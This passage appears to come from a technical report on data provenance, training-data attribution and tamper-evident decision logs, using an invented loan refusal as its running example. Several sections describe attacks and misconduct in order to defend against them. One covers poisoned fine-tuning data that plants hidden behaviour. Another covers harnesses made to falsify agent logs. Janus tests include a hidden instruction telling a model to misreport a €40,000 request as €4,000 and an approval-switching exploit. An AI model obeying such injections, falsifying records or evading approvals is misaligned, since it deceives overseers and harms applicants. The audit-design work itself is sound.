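These records form a lineage graph, which links each dataset, processing step and model version to what it was made from. PROV, the W3C vocabulary for describing such histories through entities, activities and agents, has standard names for the links. In *PROV Model Primer*, Gil and Miles (2013) explain that an activity "used" one entity and "generated" another, that one entity "was derived from" another, and that an agent was "associated with" an activity, possibly on behalf of an employer. The arrows in the graph point back in time. Each revision of a file counts as a new entity, so a faulty credit file stays in the graph after it is corrected.

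In one example, a blogger suspects an error in a newspaper's crime chart. She follows the links from the chart to the regional totals behind it, and from there to a government dataset and a list of regions. She also finds who compiled the chart and which company he worked for. The newspaper, the chart company and the government agency each supplied part of this record, and she can combine the parts because all three used the same vocabulary.

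W3C published the twelve PROV documents in April 2013 and made four of them formal recommendations, as Dublin Core notes. The vocabulary is still in use, and Croissant adopted it for provenance in version 1.1 in January 2026.

PROV standardises how to express a history, but not how much of it to record. A credit agency could describe its merge as one activity with 300 input files, omit the matching rule, and still produce valid PROV. PROV also cannot prevent someone from recording a false source.

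### Following a false entry forwards

Suppose that in October 2026 the credit agency discovers that one of the borrower's two missed payments belonged to someone else. In January, a creditor had uploaded it under the wrong customer number. The agency and the lender have kept these links, simplified here:

| Item | Made from | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| January upload, covering 60,000 customers | The creditor's accounts | Creditor |
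| Credit database, 31 January | January upload and 300 others | Credit agency |
| Training sample of 400,000 credit files | Credit database, 31 January | Credit agency |
| Scorecard, version 5 | Training sample, code and settings | Lender |
| Credit database, 9 June | Credit database, 31 January, and later uploads | Credit agency |
| Credit report on the borrower | Credit database, 9 June | Credit agency |
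| Refusal of the loan, 9 June | Credit report and scorecard, version 5 | Lender |

PROV's arrows lead from the refusal back to the upload. To find what the error affected, an investigator starts at the upload, follows the arrows in reverse and lists everything found along the way. This search reaches the refusal by two routes.

One way the false entry could have affected the decision is as an input, through the credit report. In that case, the lender can correct the entry and recalculate the score, which on the scorecard described earlier leaves the borrower 5 points short of approval. The credit report of the person who really missed the payment looked better than it should have, and a lender may have given him a loan he could not afford.

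The other route goes through the training sample to the scorecard, and then to every application that version 5 scored, say 18,200. The error could have affected any of these decisions, but two faulty files among 400,000 would hardly change the points on a scorecard. The lender can confirm this by retraining with the corrected files and counting how many of the 18,200 decisions change. If the creditor had mixed up the whole upload, many more decisions could change.

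The size of the search also depends on how precisely the agency recorded where its data came from. If it recorded only which uploads went into the database, it has to check all 60,000 customers in the January upload. If it linked each entry to its upload and customer number, it can narrow the search to two customers. Croissant lets publishers attach provenance to a whole dataset, a file, a column or a single value. Recording provenance for single values takes more storage and effort, but it is worth doing for facts that can lead a lender to refuse someone a loan.

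Each missing link leaves a different question unanswered.

| Missing link | Question that nobody can answer |
|---|---|
| Entry to upload | Which creditor made the mistake, and what else did it upload that day? |
| Credit report to database | Which lenders received the false entry? |
| Training sample to database | Did any model learn from the false entry? |
| Scorecard to training sample | Which models does the lender need to train again? |
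| Refusal to credit report | Which refusals relied on the false entry? |
| Refusal to scorecard version | Which decisions did the affected scorecard make? |

If only the link from scorecard to training sample is missing, the borrower can still have her decision corrected, but the lender cannot tell whether its model has a wider problem. Ojewale and colleagues propose that companies use common identifiers and record formats so that links don't break when data pass from one company to another. In this case, the agency would put the database version on every credit report, and the lender would copy that version into its own record.

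Kalo and Guha built a chatbot that uses such records to answer questions, and tested it on six types of user simulated by a language model. Another language model gave its answers average marks of 4.2 to 5 out of 5 for correctness, but only 3 to 4 for depth. Real borrowers might ask harder questions than the simulated users did.

### Dataset documentation and bills of materials

In 2018 Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, in which a dataset's creators answer a standard list of questions about why and how they collected the data. Datasheets are easy to read, but someone has to write them by hand. Ojewale and colleagues point out that datasheets, like model cards, describe only a single point in time.

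Croissant puts much of this information into a form that software can read. A description must include the dataset's name, creator, licence and publication date. The creation date, provenance and file hashes are only recommended. MLCommons (2026) counts 700,000 datasets with Croissant descriptions, and the large repositories Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML embed them in their pages. Many of these descriptions may contain no provenance. Mistakes are also easy to make. The first example in the specification gives 32-digit codes as SHA-256 hashes, which have 64 digits, so any check against them would fail.

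A bill of materials lists the components of a whole system. Software companies already use these lists to find out quickly whether a newly discovered security flaw affects them. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary guidance on the minimum that a bill of materials for an AI system should contain. It has ten items for each dataset, including a hash, the licence, the sensitivity of the data and their provenance, which covers the sources and how the data were collected, cleaned and labelled. For each model it includes a hash and any earlier model that the developers built on. Someone compiling the bill without access to the model file may enter its hash as "unknown".

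The G7 list has no item for the date of collection or the legal basis, so a lender that followed it exactly would still fail to record two facts from the start of the procedure. The working group cautions that a bill of materials does little for security until companies connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

Two formats compete for these lists. One is CycloneDX, which comes from OWASP, a security foundation, and is now at version 1.7. The standards body Ecma published the second edition of the matching standard in December 2025 (Ecma International, *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification*, 2025). OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, from March 2026, recommends identifying a model by its repository and the identifier of the exact revision, because a name like "Qwen-7B" can refer to many revisions. OWASP planned to release version 2.0 in autumn 2026 and expected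 Ecma's approval in December. According to OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 Coming Soon*, this version can record the legal basis for each use of personal data. More than 300 tools work with CycloneDX, but it is mostly used for ordinary software.

The rival format, SPDX, is also changing. The project released a first test version of SPDX 3.1 in January and warned that some features might be dropped (SPDX, 2026). A draft ISO standard includes SPDX's separate profiles for datasets and AI.

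Bills of materials are useful for finding out whether a company uses a particular model or dataset anywhere. In the loan case, a bill of materials could show that version 5 of the scorecard came from the January training sample, but it would not show that two of the 400,000 files were wrong, or which applicants were refused under that scorecard.

### Missing and wrong licences

All these formats depend on what people enter. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023) audited more than 1,800 text datasets in *The Data Provenance Initiative*. Popular hosting sites listed no licence for more than 70% of them, and more than half of the licences listed were wrong. The errors often made a dataset look freer to use than its creators intended. The researchers reduced the share without a licence to about 30% by checking the original papers and web pages, which means most of the missing information was available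 but had not been recorded on the hosting sites.

A dataset's licence can be correct and still omit restrictions on the material inside it. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap* (2024), a later study by the group, examined nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of the content came from sources that did not allow commercial use. A company that checked only the dataset's licence would usually have missed the source restrictions.

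Since then, Croissant has made the licence a required field, and version 1.1 lets publishers state permitted uses in a form that software can check. This should reduce the number of missing licences. It may do less for accuracy, because a repository can fill in the description from an existing data card and copy over a wrong licence, which software would then enforce.

### Why nobody can rebuild the records later

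Someone filling the gaps later usually has only the finished dataset and the live internet. Many of the original pages will have disappeared or changed. The surviving pages may not be the original sources, because the same article often appears on dozens of sites. Developers who remove duplicates keep one copy, which may come from a site that republished the article without permission. The address in the dataset then leads to the wrong owner and the wrong licence.

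Synthetic text, written by a language model, has no original page to find. Its history is the model version, the instructions and the date, which only the person who generated it can record. The G7 list therefore includes the method used to create synthetic data. But that record traces the text only as far as the model, and most companies do not reveal exactly what their models were trained on.

A lender that adapts such a base model has the same problem. The EU AI Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models to describe the type and provenance of their training data to companies that build on them, as *Transparency towards Stakeholders* explains. That description does not include the list of files that a lineage search would need. Open models such as OLMo are an exception, because their developers publish the composition of the data and the filters they applied.

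### Proofs about confidential data and models

Companies often refuse to show auditors their data or models. Zero-knowledge proofs can let auditors verify claims about both without seeing them. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* applies these proofs to a lender that must prove its credit scores come from the approved model.

The lender first publishes a hash of the model, which commits it to that version. For a given application, its software then produces a proof of the statement

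C(x, w) = y

Here C is the calculation rewritten as additions and multiplications, x is the public information (including the hash), w is the secret information (such as the model's parameters), and y is the public result. The auditor's software can check the proof without seeing w. If the lender changes even one parameter, the hash no longer matches and the old proofs become useless.

The researchers needed 0.74 seconds to prove one score from a small credit-risk neural network with about 7,800 parameters, and 0.15 seconds to check the proof. Calculating the score took under 7 millionths of a second, so the proof took about 110,000 times as long. That is fast enough for a disputed refusal. For millions of routine scores, the lender could prove a random 1%, which reduces the average time to about 8 thousandths of a second but leaves the other 99% with much weaker protection.

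The proof applies to a slightly rounded copy of the model. The rounding error can reach 0.1%, or about half a point on a score of 530, which could matter to an applicant at the pass mark. More seriously, the proof covers only the model the lender committed to, and the lender could run a different one for real customers. Volkswagen did something similar with cars that behaved differently during emissions tests. To rule out a switch, the auditor also needs evidence from the running system, for example from secure hardware that reports which model it has loaded.

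Proving how a company trained a model takes much more computation. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues proved the training of an image classifier with 10 million parameters. The proof took only 0.13 seconds to check, but each training step took 15 minutes to prove. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take more than three months, and today's large language models have thousands of times as many parameters. Another system, ZKAudit, can prove facts about both the training and the data, such as whether a dataset contains certain copyrighted works, but its tests also used fairly small models.

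Such a proof would not have helped the borrower. The lender could prove that it trained the scorecard on exactly the 400,000 files it had committed to, and the proof would be valid even though two of the files were wrong.

### Harmful data of known origin

Complete provenance records do not guarantee good data. A lender can know the source, licence and hash of every past loan record and still train a model on decisions by staff who discriminated. Provenance helps an auditor trace those decisions to a particular branch and period, but only after someone suspects the problem.

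Checking each item before training does not guarantee safety either. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model behave badly. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., 2026) found that data with little effect on their own can give a small model a hidden behaviour when combined with other, harmless data, an effect that inspecting items one at a time cannot reveal.

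Developers therefore have to test the trained model as well as the sources it was built from. If a test reveals bad behaviour, they can look up exactly which sources went into that version in the lineage graph. They can then leave out one source or group of sources at a time, retrain, and see which removal makes the behaviour disappear.

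## Tracing an output to training data or sources

Researchers could measure what particular documents contributed to a language model by retraining it without them. This is usually too expensive, so they have developed cheaper methods that start from an output and look for the training documents that contributed to it.

These methods answer four different questions, which people often confuse. Suppose a lender's language model drafts a note on the refused borrower that includes the sentence "People who miss two payments in a year are three times as likely to default." A reader who wants to know where this came from could ask:

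- Does any training document contain these exact words?
- Which training documents does the model represent as similar to this sentence?
- Which training documents caused the sentence, so that the model would have written something else without them?
- Does a document that the system looked up for this case, such as a research report in the lender's files, support the sentence?

Each question can have a different answer. A blog might contain the exact sentence, even though the model learned the claim from 50 news stories that word it differently. The cited report, meanwhile, might contain the phrase "twice as likely".

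### Word-for-word matches

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presented a system that searches the entire training data of the open OLMo models for exact matches with a response. The system sorts every position in the training text in advance, alphabetically by the words that follow it, so it can look up any phrase as if in a dictionary. Each search takes about 40 steps, even among trillions of tokens.

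For each token in a response, the system finds the longest passage starting there that also occurs in the training data. It drops passages that lie inside longer ones, then keeps the most distinctive, about one for every 20 tokens in the response (23 for a response of 458 tokens). It ranks distinctiveness by the product of the frequencies of a passage's tokens, lowest first, which favors long passages with unusual words. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and sorts them by BM25, a standard search-engine formula that scores shared words and gives more weight to rare ones.

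The index for the largest OLMo model covers 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. Tracing an average response took about 4.5 seconds on a machine with 40 terabytes of fast disk space and no graphics processors. The developer has to keep the exact text from every stage of training, but nothing else about the training run. Outsiders cannot run such a search on a model whose training text is secret.

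A match proves that the words were in the training data. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the output or as evidence for it. The search also misses paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the search on program code with renamed variables. For passages of more than 15 tokens, the search ranked the true source far lower than a competing method did.

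Matches are also rare in the decision, the part of an output that matters most to the borrower. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced an OLMo model's moral judgements and found 86% of the matched tokens in the model's reasoning and only about 1% in the decision. Decisions are much shorter than the reasoning, which probably explains part of the difference. But a one-word output such as "refuse" contains almost no text for a search to match.

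### Similar documents

Similarity search can find training passages that paraphrase an output. A neural network converts each training passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Software converts the output in the same way and returns the passages whose lists are closest to the output's list.

Madsen and colleagues built such a search for Steerling-8B, the language model with a built-in concept layer. As their labelling model assigned concepts to the training text, they saved its list of 1,024 numbers for each of about 11 billion passages. They compressed each list from 4,096 bytes to 64, but the index still takes up 808 gigabytes. When they searched for 1,000 passages already in the index, the right passage was among the first ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that the compression does little harm to the search, but it doesn't show that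 the results explain an output.

The lists in the index come from the labelling model, not Steerling, so the software averages Steerling's internal state over the output passage and a small network translates that average into the labelling model's format. Madsen and colleagues describe the method as a proxy for influence, not a causal account.

Guide Labs was less careful in an earlier post about Steerling, where it described the search as tracing an output to the training documents "that shaped it". In one example, Steerling wrote about a mathematician who finds a puzzling sequence of numbers, and the search returned a description of a children's book about a school detective. The two texts have a similar style, but this does not show that the model would have written a different story if that description had not been in its training data.

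Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested similarity search by teaching invented facts to Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, so that only their own documents could have supplied the answers. When they searched by comparing the model's internal states, they found few of those documents in any setting. They compared only the final layer's state at the last token, so a comparison that used more of the internal states might do better.

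### The influence formula on three numbers

Influence functions estimate how an output would differ if the developer had trained the model without a particular example. Statisticians devised them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. The method gives every training example a weight of 1 and calculates how quickly the output changes as one weight starts to fall. It uses that rate to estimate the effect of reducing the weight to 0, which is equivalent to removing the example.

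Suppose the "model" is simply the mean of 2, 4 and 9, which is 5. If 9 has weight w, the mean is

m(w) = (2 + 4 + 9w) / (2 + w)

At w = 1 the slope of this curve is (9 − 5)/3 = 1.33, so the formula predicts that removing 9 will lower the mean by 1.33, to 3.67. The mean of 2 and 4 is actually 3, a drop of 2.

The prediction is wrong because the formula uses the initial slope throughout, while the actual slope, 12/(2 + w)², rises from 1.33 at w = 1 to 3 at w = 0. As the weight on 9 falls, the total weight falls too, so each further reduction moves the mean more.

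With 400,000 numbers instead of three, the formula's error for removing one number would be negligible, but the error grows with the share removed. Removing 1% of the numbers shifts the mean about 1% further than the formula predicts, and removing 20% shifts it 25% further. The error matters because auditors and copyright holders often ask about large groups of documents, such as everything from one publisher.

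For a neural network, the formula becomes

change in loss on the output ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(output)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(example)

Here n is the number of training examples, and the loss L measures prediction error. The gradient ∇L lists how quickly the loss changes with each parameter, and the Hessian H describes how the slopes of the average training loss change. If the loss for the three numbers is (m − x)²/2, then H is 1 and the gradient for 9 is 5 − 9 = −4. One third of −4 is again −1.33.

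Applying the formula to large models introduces other errors. The formula assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss, but *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers rarely train neural networks that far. H also has an entry for every pair of parameters, which is 64 quintillion entries for a model with 8 billion parameters, so every practical method has to approximate it.

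Repeated claims are also harder to trace. If 50 news stories make the same claim about missed payments, removing any one of them may not change the model's output, even though the model would never have learned the claim if all 50 had been removed. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) acknowledges that influence functions may miss such group effects.

### What influence estimates cost

EK-FAC, a widely used method, approximates H separately for each layer of the model. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) used EK-FAC on an OLMo model with about 1 billion parameters. Scoring 100,000 documents for one prompt took about an hour on 16 GPUs. At that rate, scoring all 3.2 billion OLMo documents would take more than three years per prompt.

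They also compared the results with BM25, a word-matching method that takes far less computation. For each prompt, the two methods shared an average of 11 of their top 100 documents, whereas unrelated rankings would share about 0.1. They suggest using word matching to choose candidates and influence to rank them, but this would miss influential documents that share few words with the output.

A developer can save time by storing a compressed gradient for every training example. *LoRIF* (2026) did this for a 70-billion-parameter model and 3.8 million examples from fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. It also says that gradient-based methods have remained impractical for the largest models.

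*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the initial slope exactly, without approximating H, by working backwards through every step of training. The developer must therefore be able to replay the run, which requires the starting parameters, data order, random seeds and some saved intermediate states. Tracing each output takes three to five times as much computing as training the model did.

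*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to reduce the computation needed to explain many outputs. One backward pass can process a weighted sum of several outputs, and a few well-chosen sums are enough to estimate the scores for each output. The paper tests this on a language model with 92 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

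### Tests against retraining

To check an influence method, researchers remove random parts of the training data, retrain the model and compare the changes in its outputs with those the method predicted. They usually report the rank correlation between the two, where 0 is no better than chance.

MAGIC does very well on this test for short training runs. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small Google model, and removed random 1% portions of the data. MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the real changes, while two older methods did no better than guessing. The predictions became less accurate when more data was removed, as the example of the mean would suggest.

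Results for a whole training run are much worse. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. When the researchers applied MAGIC to the full run of 30,518 steps, 45% of the scores became too large for the computer to represent. Capping the numbers fixed that, but the correlation was then only about 0.2, which they could not distinguish from chance. *STRIDE* (2026) tested models of up to 1.38 billion parameters and reports that its new method did best. Two older methods scored no higher than 0.15.

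| Training that researchers tried to explain | Method | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of Gemma-2B, 1% of data removed | MAGIC | 0.97 |
| 100 steps of training, 152 million parameters | MAGIC | 0.86–0.99 |
| Full training run, 86 million parameters | MAGIC | 0.17–0.22 |
| Full training runs, 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters | Two older methods | 0.07–0.15 |

Even accurate influence scores may apply to only one training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the training algorithm, the new ranking of the same passages barely correlated with the old one (0.09 at most). Shuffling the data differently would have changed which documents ranked as most influential.

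Findings about whole types of data were more stable. When Lee and colleagues removed the worked examples from part of the training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random. The worked examples had the same format as the test, which probably explains some of the effect. A developer can therefore have good evidence that a skill came from one type of document without knowing which individual documents mattered.

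Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence methods find the training sentences that teach a model a fact. They trained one model on all the text and another without the sentences that mention both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They examined facts that only the first model had learned. Of the ten sentences with the highest influence scores, at most 35% on average mentioned both parts, and at most 26% for models trained on Wikipedia.

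The other sentences were not necessarily mistakes, because many mentioned only one part of the fact, and a model can learn something from those too. Removing sentences about Warsaw can even help a model name Prague as the Czech capital, because the model becomes less likely to answer Warsaw. But an auditor looking for the source of a claim would mostly find sentences that do not state it.

Repeating a fact across documents made its sources harder to find, by as much as the theory suggests. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the influence method TRAK found about 90% of the source documents when one document contained each fact, but under 10% when 50 did. EK-FAC, another influence method, fell from 70% to 45%. Simple word matching worked well throughout, helped by the distinctive names in the invented facts.

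They traced much of the problem to the loss function. If a model predicts a token with probability p, the usual gradient is 1 − p times the gradient of an alternative loss based on the odds, p/(1 − p). At p = 0.99, the usual gradient is a hundredth as large. The tokens that state a well-learned fact therefore contribute almost nothing to the document's gradient compared with the other tokens. Switching to the alternative loss and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of sources found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

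The new loss also helped on a separate set of facts. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retraining lowered the model's accuracy by 40% with the new loss, compared with 8% before. However, this result concerns fine-tuning and single-token answers, and a paragraph from a model trained on trillions of tokens is much harder to trace.

### Citations to retrieved documents

Many systems look up documents before they answer. The lender's system might search its policies, research reports and the borrower's credit report, and insert the best-matching passages into the prompt. The language model then writes its note, citing those passages. This adds little to the cost of an answer and requires nothing from the original training run, but the lender has to store the passages as they were when the note was written.

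*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes software that records the hash of each retrieved passage and links it to the model's conclusion. An auditor can then confirm which text the model received. The software does not check whether the passage is true or whether the conclusion follows from it.

A citation is correct if the document supports the claim, and faithful if the model relied on that document to make the claim. Many citations are incorrect. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu et al., 2025) found that even with web search, about 30% of the statements in GPT-4o's answers to medical questions had no support in the sources it cited, and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025) reported that journalists found serious sourcing problems in 31% of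 AI assistants' answers about the news.

A correct citation can still be unfaithful, because a model may generate a statement from its training and then cite a document that happens to agree. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat et al., 2025) found that up to 57% of citations in its experiment were unfaithful in this sense. That figure comes from older models.

Faithfulness is much easier to test for a retrieved document than for a training document, because the test doesn't require retraining the model. The tester can change "twice as likely" in the research report to "five times as likely" and rerun the system several times. If the note still contains "three times" in nearly every run, the model did not take the figure from the report. An employee can test correctness by comparing a sample of claims with the cited passages.

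### Uses for auditors, copyright holders and borrowers

An auditor can use exact matching to check whether the audit questions were already in the training data, in which case a good score would prove little. Influence scores can suggest which data to investigate, but the auditor should then have the developer retrain the model without those data. Retraining is realistic when the lender has fine-tuned a model on its own files, but rarely when the data were part of a large model's original training.

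For a copyright claimant, a long, distinctive match is strong evidence that the text was in the training data and that the model can reproduce it. It does not show which copy the model learned from. Finding no match does not clear the developer, because the model may have paraphrased the work.

Influence scores are too unreliable to determine payments to authors. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that errors could lead to unfair compensation and unwarranted blame. A payment could also depend on the random seed, or fall because other websites had copied the author's article.

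A correct citation helps the borrower most. If the note cites a line in her credit report, she knows which entry to check. She should also know whether the system relied on that line, because if it didn't, correcting the line may change nothing. A list of influential training documents would be much less useful to her, because she cannot correct a news story that the model was trained on years ago.

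Some vendors may advertise all this as "full traceability". A vendor can reasonably promise to keep its training text searchable and to record every retrieved passage. The evidence does not support promises to identify the training documents that caused any given answer, or to divide credit for the answer among their authors. A lender that hears either of those promises should ask for the results of retraining tests on the model it is buying, including how much data the vendor removed and whether the same documents ranked highest under a different random seed.

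## Recording each decision as it is made

Credit files change, so a citation to a credit report helps the refused borrower only if the lender kept the version its model used. The rest of the evidence behind the refusal can also be lost, because vendors update their models and engineers edit prompts. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites compliance guidance to record each event as it happens instead of reconstructing it at the end of the workflow.

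Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented bank, whose chatbot recommends a mortgage that the underwriters later find unsuitable for the customer. To investigate, the bank must find out which model version was in use at the time, which prompt template and settings it used, and whether anyone had made an emergency change. These details are often scattered across configuration files, testing tools and emails, whereas a decision record keeps them in one place.

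### The contents of a decision record

In the loan case, a language model reads the borrower's documents and fills in a form, and the scorecard determines the outcome. The lender's record of the refusal might look like this (some details are invented).

| Field | Entry for the refused loan | Reason to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Input snapshot | Payslip, bank statement and credit report as they stood on 9 June | The credit file will change |
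| Data and model versions | Credit database of 9 June; scorecard version 5; exact release of the language model | If one of them turns out to be faulty, the lender can find every decision it affected |
| Prompt and retrieved passages | Extraction prompt, version 12; policy page on irregular income | The model's output depends on all the text it received |
| Settings | Temperature 0; pass mark 530 | The same score could mean approval under another pass mark |
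| Output | Completed form with quoted passages; 500 points; refusal | The borrower can check each fact |
| Explanation | Letter naming the missed payments and debt share; method and baseline used | An auditor can test the reasons she actually received |
| Tool calls | Request to the credit agency and its reply; letter sent | Other organisations hold matching records |
| Human action | Employee opened the credit report and confirmed the refusal after six minutes | A supervisor can judge whether the review was genuine |
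| Time | Application 10:14, refusal 10:31 | It determines which rules and versions applied |
| Responsible person | Employee who confirmed the refusal; manager who approved version 5 | Someone can answer for the decision and for the model |

A lender that rents a language model needs to record the model version carefully, because a vendor's product name can refer to different releases over time. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a log format for AI coding agents with separate fields for the model the software requested and the release that produced the response.

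Whether to record the model's reasoning is harder to decide. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) leaves it out because its form differs between vendors, it can raise privacy problems, and contracts may forbid storing it. A lender should still keep it where the contract allows, since it can reveal hidden influences on the decision.

Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, looked at more than 25 existing formats and found none that combined the model's output, the rules applied to it, the links to other systems and the human oversight. His own format combines all four and has ten required fields. Its three levels of detail let a company keep little more than the time of a routine event but a full record of a high-stakes decision, such as a loan refusal.

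### How a tamper-evident log works

Suppose an applicant scored 535 points, enough for approval, but an employee refused him by mistake. To hide this, the employee could later change the stored score to 500. A tamper-evident log exposes such changes by adding to each record a hash that also covers the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the new record, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, ‖ joins the two, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256.

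For example, a toy hash function multiplies the previous hash (0 for the first record) by 7, adds the score in the new record, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97.

| Record | Score | Stored hash | Hash if the first score were 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 535 | 50 | 15 |
| 2 | 545 | 22 | 68 |
| 3 | 610 | 85 | 19 |

If the employee changes only the score, anyone who recalculates the first hash gets 15 instead of the stored 50. If he also replaces the 50 with 15, the second hash no longer matches. To hide the change, he has to replace every later hash too, which changes the last one from 85 to 19. Anyone who kept a copy of the 85 can tell that the log has changed.

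With the toy function, he could avoid detection by entering a score of 438, which also gives 50. No one knows a practical way to find a second record with the same SHA-256 hash.

The final hash must therefore be kept where the lender's staff cannot change it, such as with an auditor or a time-stamping service. *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, would use officially qualified timestamps, which EU law presumes to be intact. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish hashes on a public blockchain instead, so that two companies in a dispute need not agree in advance on whom to trust. They estimate that publishing one hash for every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network.

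Checking a single record against the final hash of a hash chain is slow, because it means recalculating every hash after that record. A hash tree is faster. Software hashes the records in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one hash, called the root, remains. To prove that the third of eight records belongs to the tree, the lender supplies the hash of the fourth record, the combined hash of the first two and the combined hash of the last four. The checker combines these three hashes with the third record and compares the result with the published root.

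Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of one million records needs a proof of about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. The lender could prove to the borrower that her refusal is in the log without showing her anyone else's data.

### Records of agents that act through tools

A valid chain shows that nobody changed the records after the software wrote them. If a creditor reported a missed payment by mistake, the chain protects the false entry just as it would a true one. It also cannot reveal a decision that the software never recorded.

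These gaps matter most for AI agents, which are language models that use tools to take actions such as sending emails or making payments. A program called a harness passes the model's requests to the tools and usually also writes the log.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 agent frameworks and found that in each one, only the harness wrote the record. They then made a coding agent's harness falsify its log while it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had not written. The log's hash chain passed verification all 28 times.

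Records can also be incomplete without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent several together, the harness rejected the reply without recording it or the rejection. SWE-agent's records were missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs, for this reason or a similar one.

Careful reading does not solve the problem. In a separate test, researchers altered some records in one place each, and panels of three volunteers noticed 37% of the altered records. The AI reviewer that caught the most found 85% of them, but it also wrongly suspected 42% of the unaltered records.

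A second record, kept by a separate process that the harness could not control, worked much better. It logged every message between the harness and the model, every program the agent started and every file it changed. The researchers found all 28 falsifications by comparing the two records. They then fixed the rules of comparison and tested them on 84 new runs, where they found 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented entries raised no false alarms. These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the result may not carry over fully to agents that work for days.

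*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) explains what an auditor can conclude from such records. In a hypothetical case, a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's signed log contains three emails with attachments and passes every check, but the firm's mail gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, or an employee may have used the same account. The auditor would not have known to ask about the fourth email without the gateway's record.

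Zhao also proves that confirming the firm's statement requires different evidence from refuting it. One email that clearly lacked approval is enough to refute the statement, provided the log of approvals is complete. To confirm it, the auditor needs independent evidence that would have revealed any unapproved email. If a necessary record is missing, the correct finding is that nobody can determine whether the statement is true.

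A lender often has independent records to check its decision log against. Its bank has a record of every loan payout, its mail system of every refusal letter, and the credit agency of every report it supplied. The lender should compare these with the log in both directions. A refusal letter with no matching decision record suggests that the log is incomplete. If a logged refusal has no matching letter, the borrower may never have received an explanation.

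### Storing the record before acting

If a system acts first and writes its record afterwards, a crash between the two leaves an action with no record. For example, an agent could pay out a loan and fail before logging who approved it. For consequential actions, it is safer to store the record first and act only after the storage system has confirmed that the record is saved.

Arslan (2026), in *Janus*, built a system around this rule:

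1. The agent proposes an action, such as paying €3,000 to an applicant.
2. Janus stores the proposal in a signed, hash-chained log.
3. A rule, another program or a person approves or refuses it, and Janus stores the answer and the resulting decision.
4. Only then may the payment go ahead.

He tested Janus with a language model on 50 invented loan applications and a lending limit of €5,000. When the prompt included the limit, the model declined every application above it. Without it, the model approved six such applications. An identical agent without Janus paid all six, while the agent under Janus paid none.

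A simple check of the amount triggered the refusals, and Arslan points out that it would have worked without Janus. The benefit of Janus was evidence, since it logged the model's reasons, the amount and the result of the check before each refusal. An auditor could confirm each refusal from the log and one public key.

The experiment also showed that the rule cannot detect a misreported amount. One application contained hidden text instructing the model to report a request for €40,000 as €4,000. In a later test that treated every application as approved, Janus paid the €4,000 because it checks the amount the agent declares against the limit, not against the application. Quoting the source passage beside each extracted amount, as the lender's form does, would make the discrepancy easier to catch.

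While designing the tests, Arslan found that an agent could obtain approval for an amount of 100 and then use it for 1,000,000. The system's audit missed the switch because each entry looked correct on its own. An approval now applies only to the exact proposal the approver was asked about. Zhao likewise requires an approval to cover the details of the action, such as an email's recipient and attachment.

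Recording a decision before acting on it is also a weaker safeguard if the agent's own software carries out the action, as it did in the lending test. That software could have ignored a refusal and made the payment anyway. Janus has a stronger mode in which a separate program holds the request until the record is stored, and a lender should use a similar arrangement for payments.

### Costs and detection rates

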